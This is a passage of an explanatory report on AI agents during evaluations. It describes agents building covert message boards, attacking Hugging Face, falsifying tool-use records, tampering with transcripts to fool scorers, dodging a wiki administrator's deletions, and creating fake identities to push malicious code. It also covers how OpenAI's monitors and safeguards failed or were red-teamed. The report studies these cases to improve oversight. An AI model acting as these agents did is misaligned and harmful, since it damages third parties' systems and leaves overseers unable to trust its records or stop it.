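The agents also tried to improve attribution. On July 13, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered something the other agent hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but nothing tied the key to a particular run. One agent seemed to trust a signature without checking it.

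The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of tool use. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they might have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. Investigators rely on transcripts to check a board, so they also need records of tool use from a system that the agents can't access.

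The board's contents are probably intact. Agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators found no case where they succeeded. The investigators couldn't rule out such changes, because agents had regained administrator access to the repository by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

### Early signals that did not stop the agents

The failure on June 27 was in how OpenAI responded. The staff who investigated the alert knew about the board and could have stopped the evaluation, but they did not treat communication between isolated agents as a reason to do so. The leaders who might have decided otherwise did not know about the board. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

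The new board also contained warning signs. At 03:32 on July 9, agents shared a key and instructions for breaking into a system outside OpenAI. At 09:41 on July 10, they posted the Hugging Face credentials. They obtained private data from the first Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. A monitor reading the board would have had 49 hours to act after the first post and 19 hours after the second.

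OpenAI doesn't report that anyone was reading the board at the time. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from tools that watched computers and networks, and the attack had ended six days before the last one. The plan was in writing before the agents carried it out, but that didn't help because no one was responsible for reading it.

### The cost of reading

The investigation took six days on site over three visits and used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

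The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't make. One missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent sent malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, one analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

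The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied to protect other agents, but weren't confident they would have noticed. An operator could reduce this risk by using a different company's model for some of the analysis and having people read a random sample in full.

Reading only the board would have taken far less computation. If the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages averaged 150 characters, they would come to about 9 million characters, or perhaps 3 or 4 million tokens, which is no more than a single long transcript. A monitor could have read every message as it arrived and used the transcripts only to follow up the suspicious ones. It would have misunderstood many messages, but it would have needed little context to recognise a list of stolen credentials.

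### Concealment from scorers and from people

At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50 per cent under a looser definition. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions of malicious code, such as the one the AI analyst played down. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It searched with the same error-prone AI analysts, so it could have missed a few serious cases.

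The agents didn't try to disguise their chains of thought either, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may not have learned to disguise them because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. This fits OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model learned to hide its intentions when training penalised its chain of thought.

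The message boards don't show that the agents were willing to be overseen. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but very few held back. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. They reasoned that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and they didn't look for a way.

Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the others for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agents could use the board to restrain each other, as here, but the same agents were also using it to break into other people's systems.

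### The posts on German-language wikis

Outside researchers later found another place where agents had been communicating. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis, most of them on a German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The posters identified themselves as OpenAI agents. They were working on timed questions that required online research, and OpenAI had apparently meant them to read the web but not write to it.

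The agents first posted successfully on May 24, and the number of posts jumped on June 16. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions. In one case, an agent posted a trick, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it worked. Von Arx and colleagues believe that these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

The site's administrator began deleting the board's pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would be deleted later. Visits from OpenAI-related internet addresses began on June 21, and posting almost stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. If so, someone at the company shut down one unsanctioned board five days before other staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue.

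Because the wiki posts were public, people outside OpenAI could study them without its permission. But without the agents' transcripts, they could only infer who the agents were and what they were trying to do, and some agents had impersonated the site's moderators. The wiki also didn't keep short edits, so some deleted pages can't be recovered.

### Agents that left messages in a British test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case involving another company's model. The institute ran one cyber security challenge 122 times in July 2026, with internet access allowed and the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

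One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Here too, agents that were meant to work separately turned a public site into a shared workspace. They did so in only a few runs, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

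The agents were also more willing to deceive people than OpenAI's had been. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Overseers therefore shouldn't assume that agents hide things only from automated scorers.

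The behaviour began on July 25. AISI discovered it on July 28, after an alert from general security monitoring about unusual data transfers, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation.

### What OpenAI's safeguards would have caught

OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards because ExploitGym measures the most a model can do. Afterwards, OpenAI tested how those safeguards and its new monitoring would have performed.

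| Safeguard | What OpenAI reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cyber security work | They would have flagged the model's high-risk responses. | Tests of maximum ability have to run without them. |
| The instructions and software used in its products | They can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. | The experiments are preliminary. |
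| A second model that reviews certain actions in advance | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. | It checks actions that need extra permissions, which posting on the board did not. |
| Expanded monitoring of chains of thought | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. | Someone would still have had to stop the run. |

The last row matters most for oversight because the responders on June 27 also received an alert. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which previously focused on internal coding, to cover training and evaluation runs of frontier models. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also writing escalation rules that list unauthorised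 coordination between agents as a trigger.

Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must stop the run, whereas in June they let it continue. This is an improvement, but it makes false alarms more disruptive, and most alarms will be false if misconduct is rare. The rule also relies on agents writing down their reasoning, which AISI expects to become less informative.

Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21 and found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the patches.

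### Reading the messages or preventing them

The incident gives good reasons to want agents' coordination to be readable. Investigators could trace a project from one agent's idea through the agents that worked on it. They could also see that a single agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A monitor with this information could have focused on a few coordinators. If the agents had exchanged vectors instead of text, investigators would have had to rely only on the agents' actions and chains of thought.

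But the board also helped the agents do more damage. Wijk and colleagues believe it let the agents do things that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, the method spread through the board within hours, and more than 90 per cent of the agents already established there joined the attack.

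Preventing communication was clearly the better policy for these evaluations. Each agent had a separate task, so OpenAI gained nothing from letting them talk. OpenAI has since moved its training and evaluation environments offline, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Prevention is hard to get right, however. After OpenAI wiped the first board and blocked the routes it knew about, agents built another in less than a day of running time. Some of them had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication. In OpenAI's October tests of the stronger environment, its testing agents still found communication across isolated tasks. An operator that forbids communication therefore still needs to look for messages, and should treat any it finds as a reason to stop the run.

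The case for prevention is weaker when agents need one another's results. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and it trains its models to work together through an official tool. For that kind of teamwork, the choice is whether to use channels that a monitor can read.

### Why a sanctioned board might have turned out differently

The agents built this board themselves, with no rules about who could post what. The investigators found little sign that the agents expected people to read it, which may be why they wrote so openly. The incident therefore can't show what would have happened on a board that OpenAI had approved and was watching.

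If OpenAI had told the agents that a monitor was reading their board, they might have behaved better, or they might have moved to one of the other channels they had already found. One agent made a backup page on the wiki, which shows that at least some agents will work around a person who interferes with their board.

An approved board could also have removed part of the motive. An agent with an impossible task could have reported it there, and someone could have withdrawn the task. The agent that asked for consent before sending an email was willing to accept a refusal from another agent and might have accepted one from a person. But most agents went ahead with actions they knew were out of bounds, so a place to ask for permission wouldn't have been enough.

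The record is also poor evidence of how accurate a monitor would be. Most of the messages were about cheating, whereas a normal team's board would contain mostly honest work. A monitor that flagged almost everything could do well on the OpenAI messages but would be useless on a normal board, because most of its flags would be false alarms.

Researchers could answer these questions with a controlled experiment that gives similar agents the same mix of possible and impossible tasks in a sealed environment. Some agents would have no board, some would have a board with no announced monitor, and some would have a board and know that a monitor was reading it and could intervene. The researchers would compare how often agents cheated, how much of their communication moved off the board, and how quickly the monitor stopped them.
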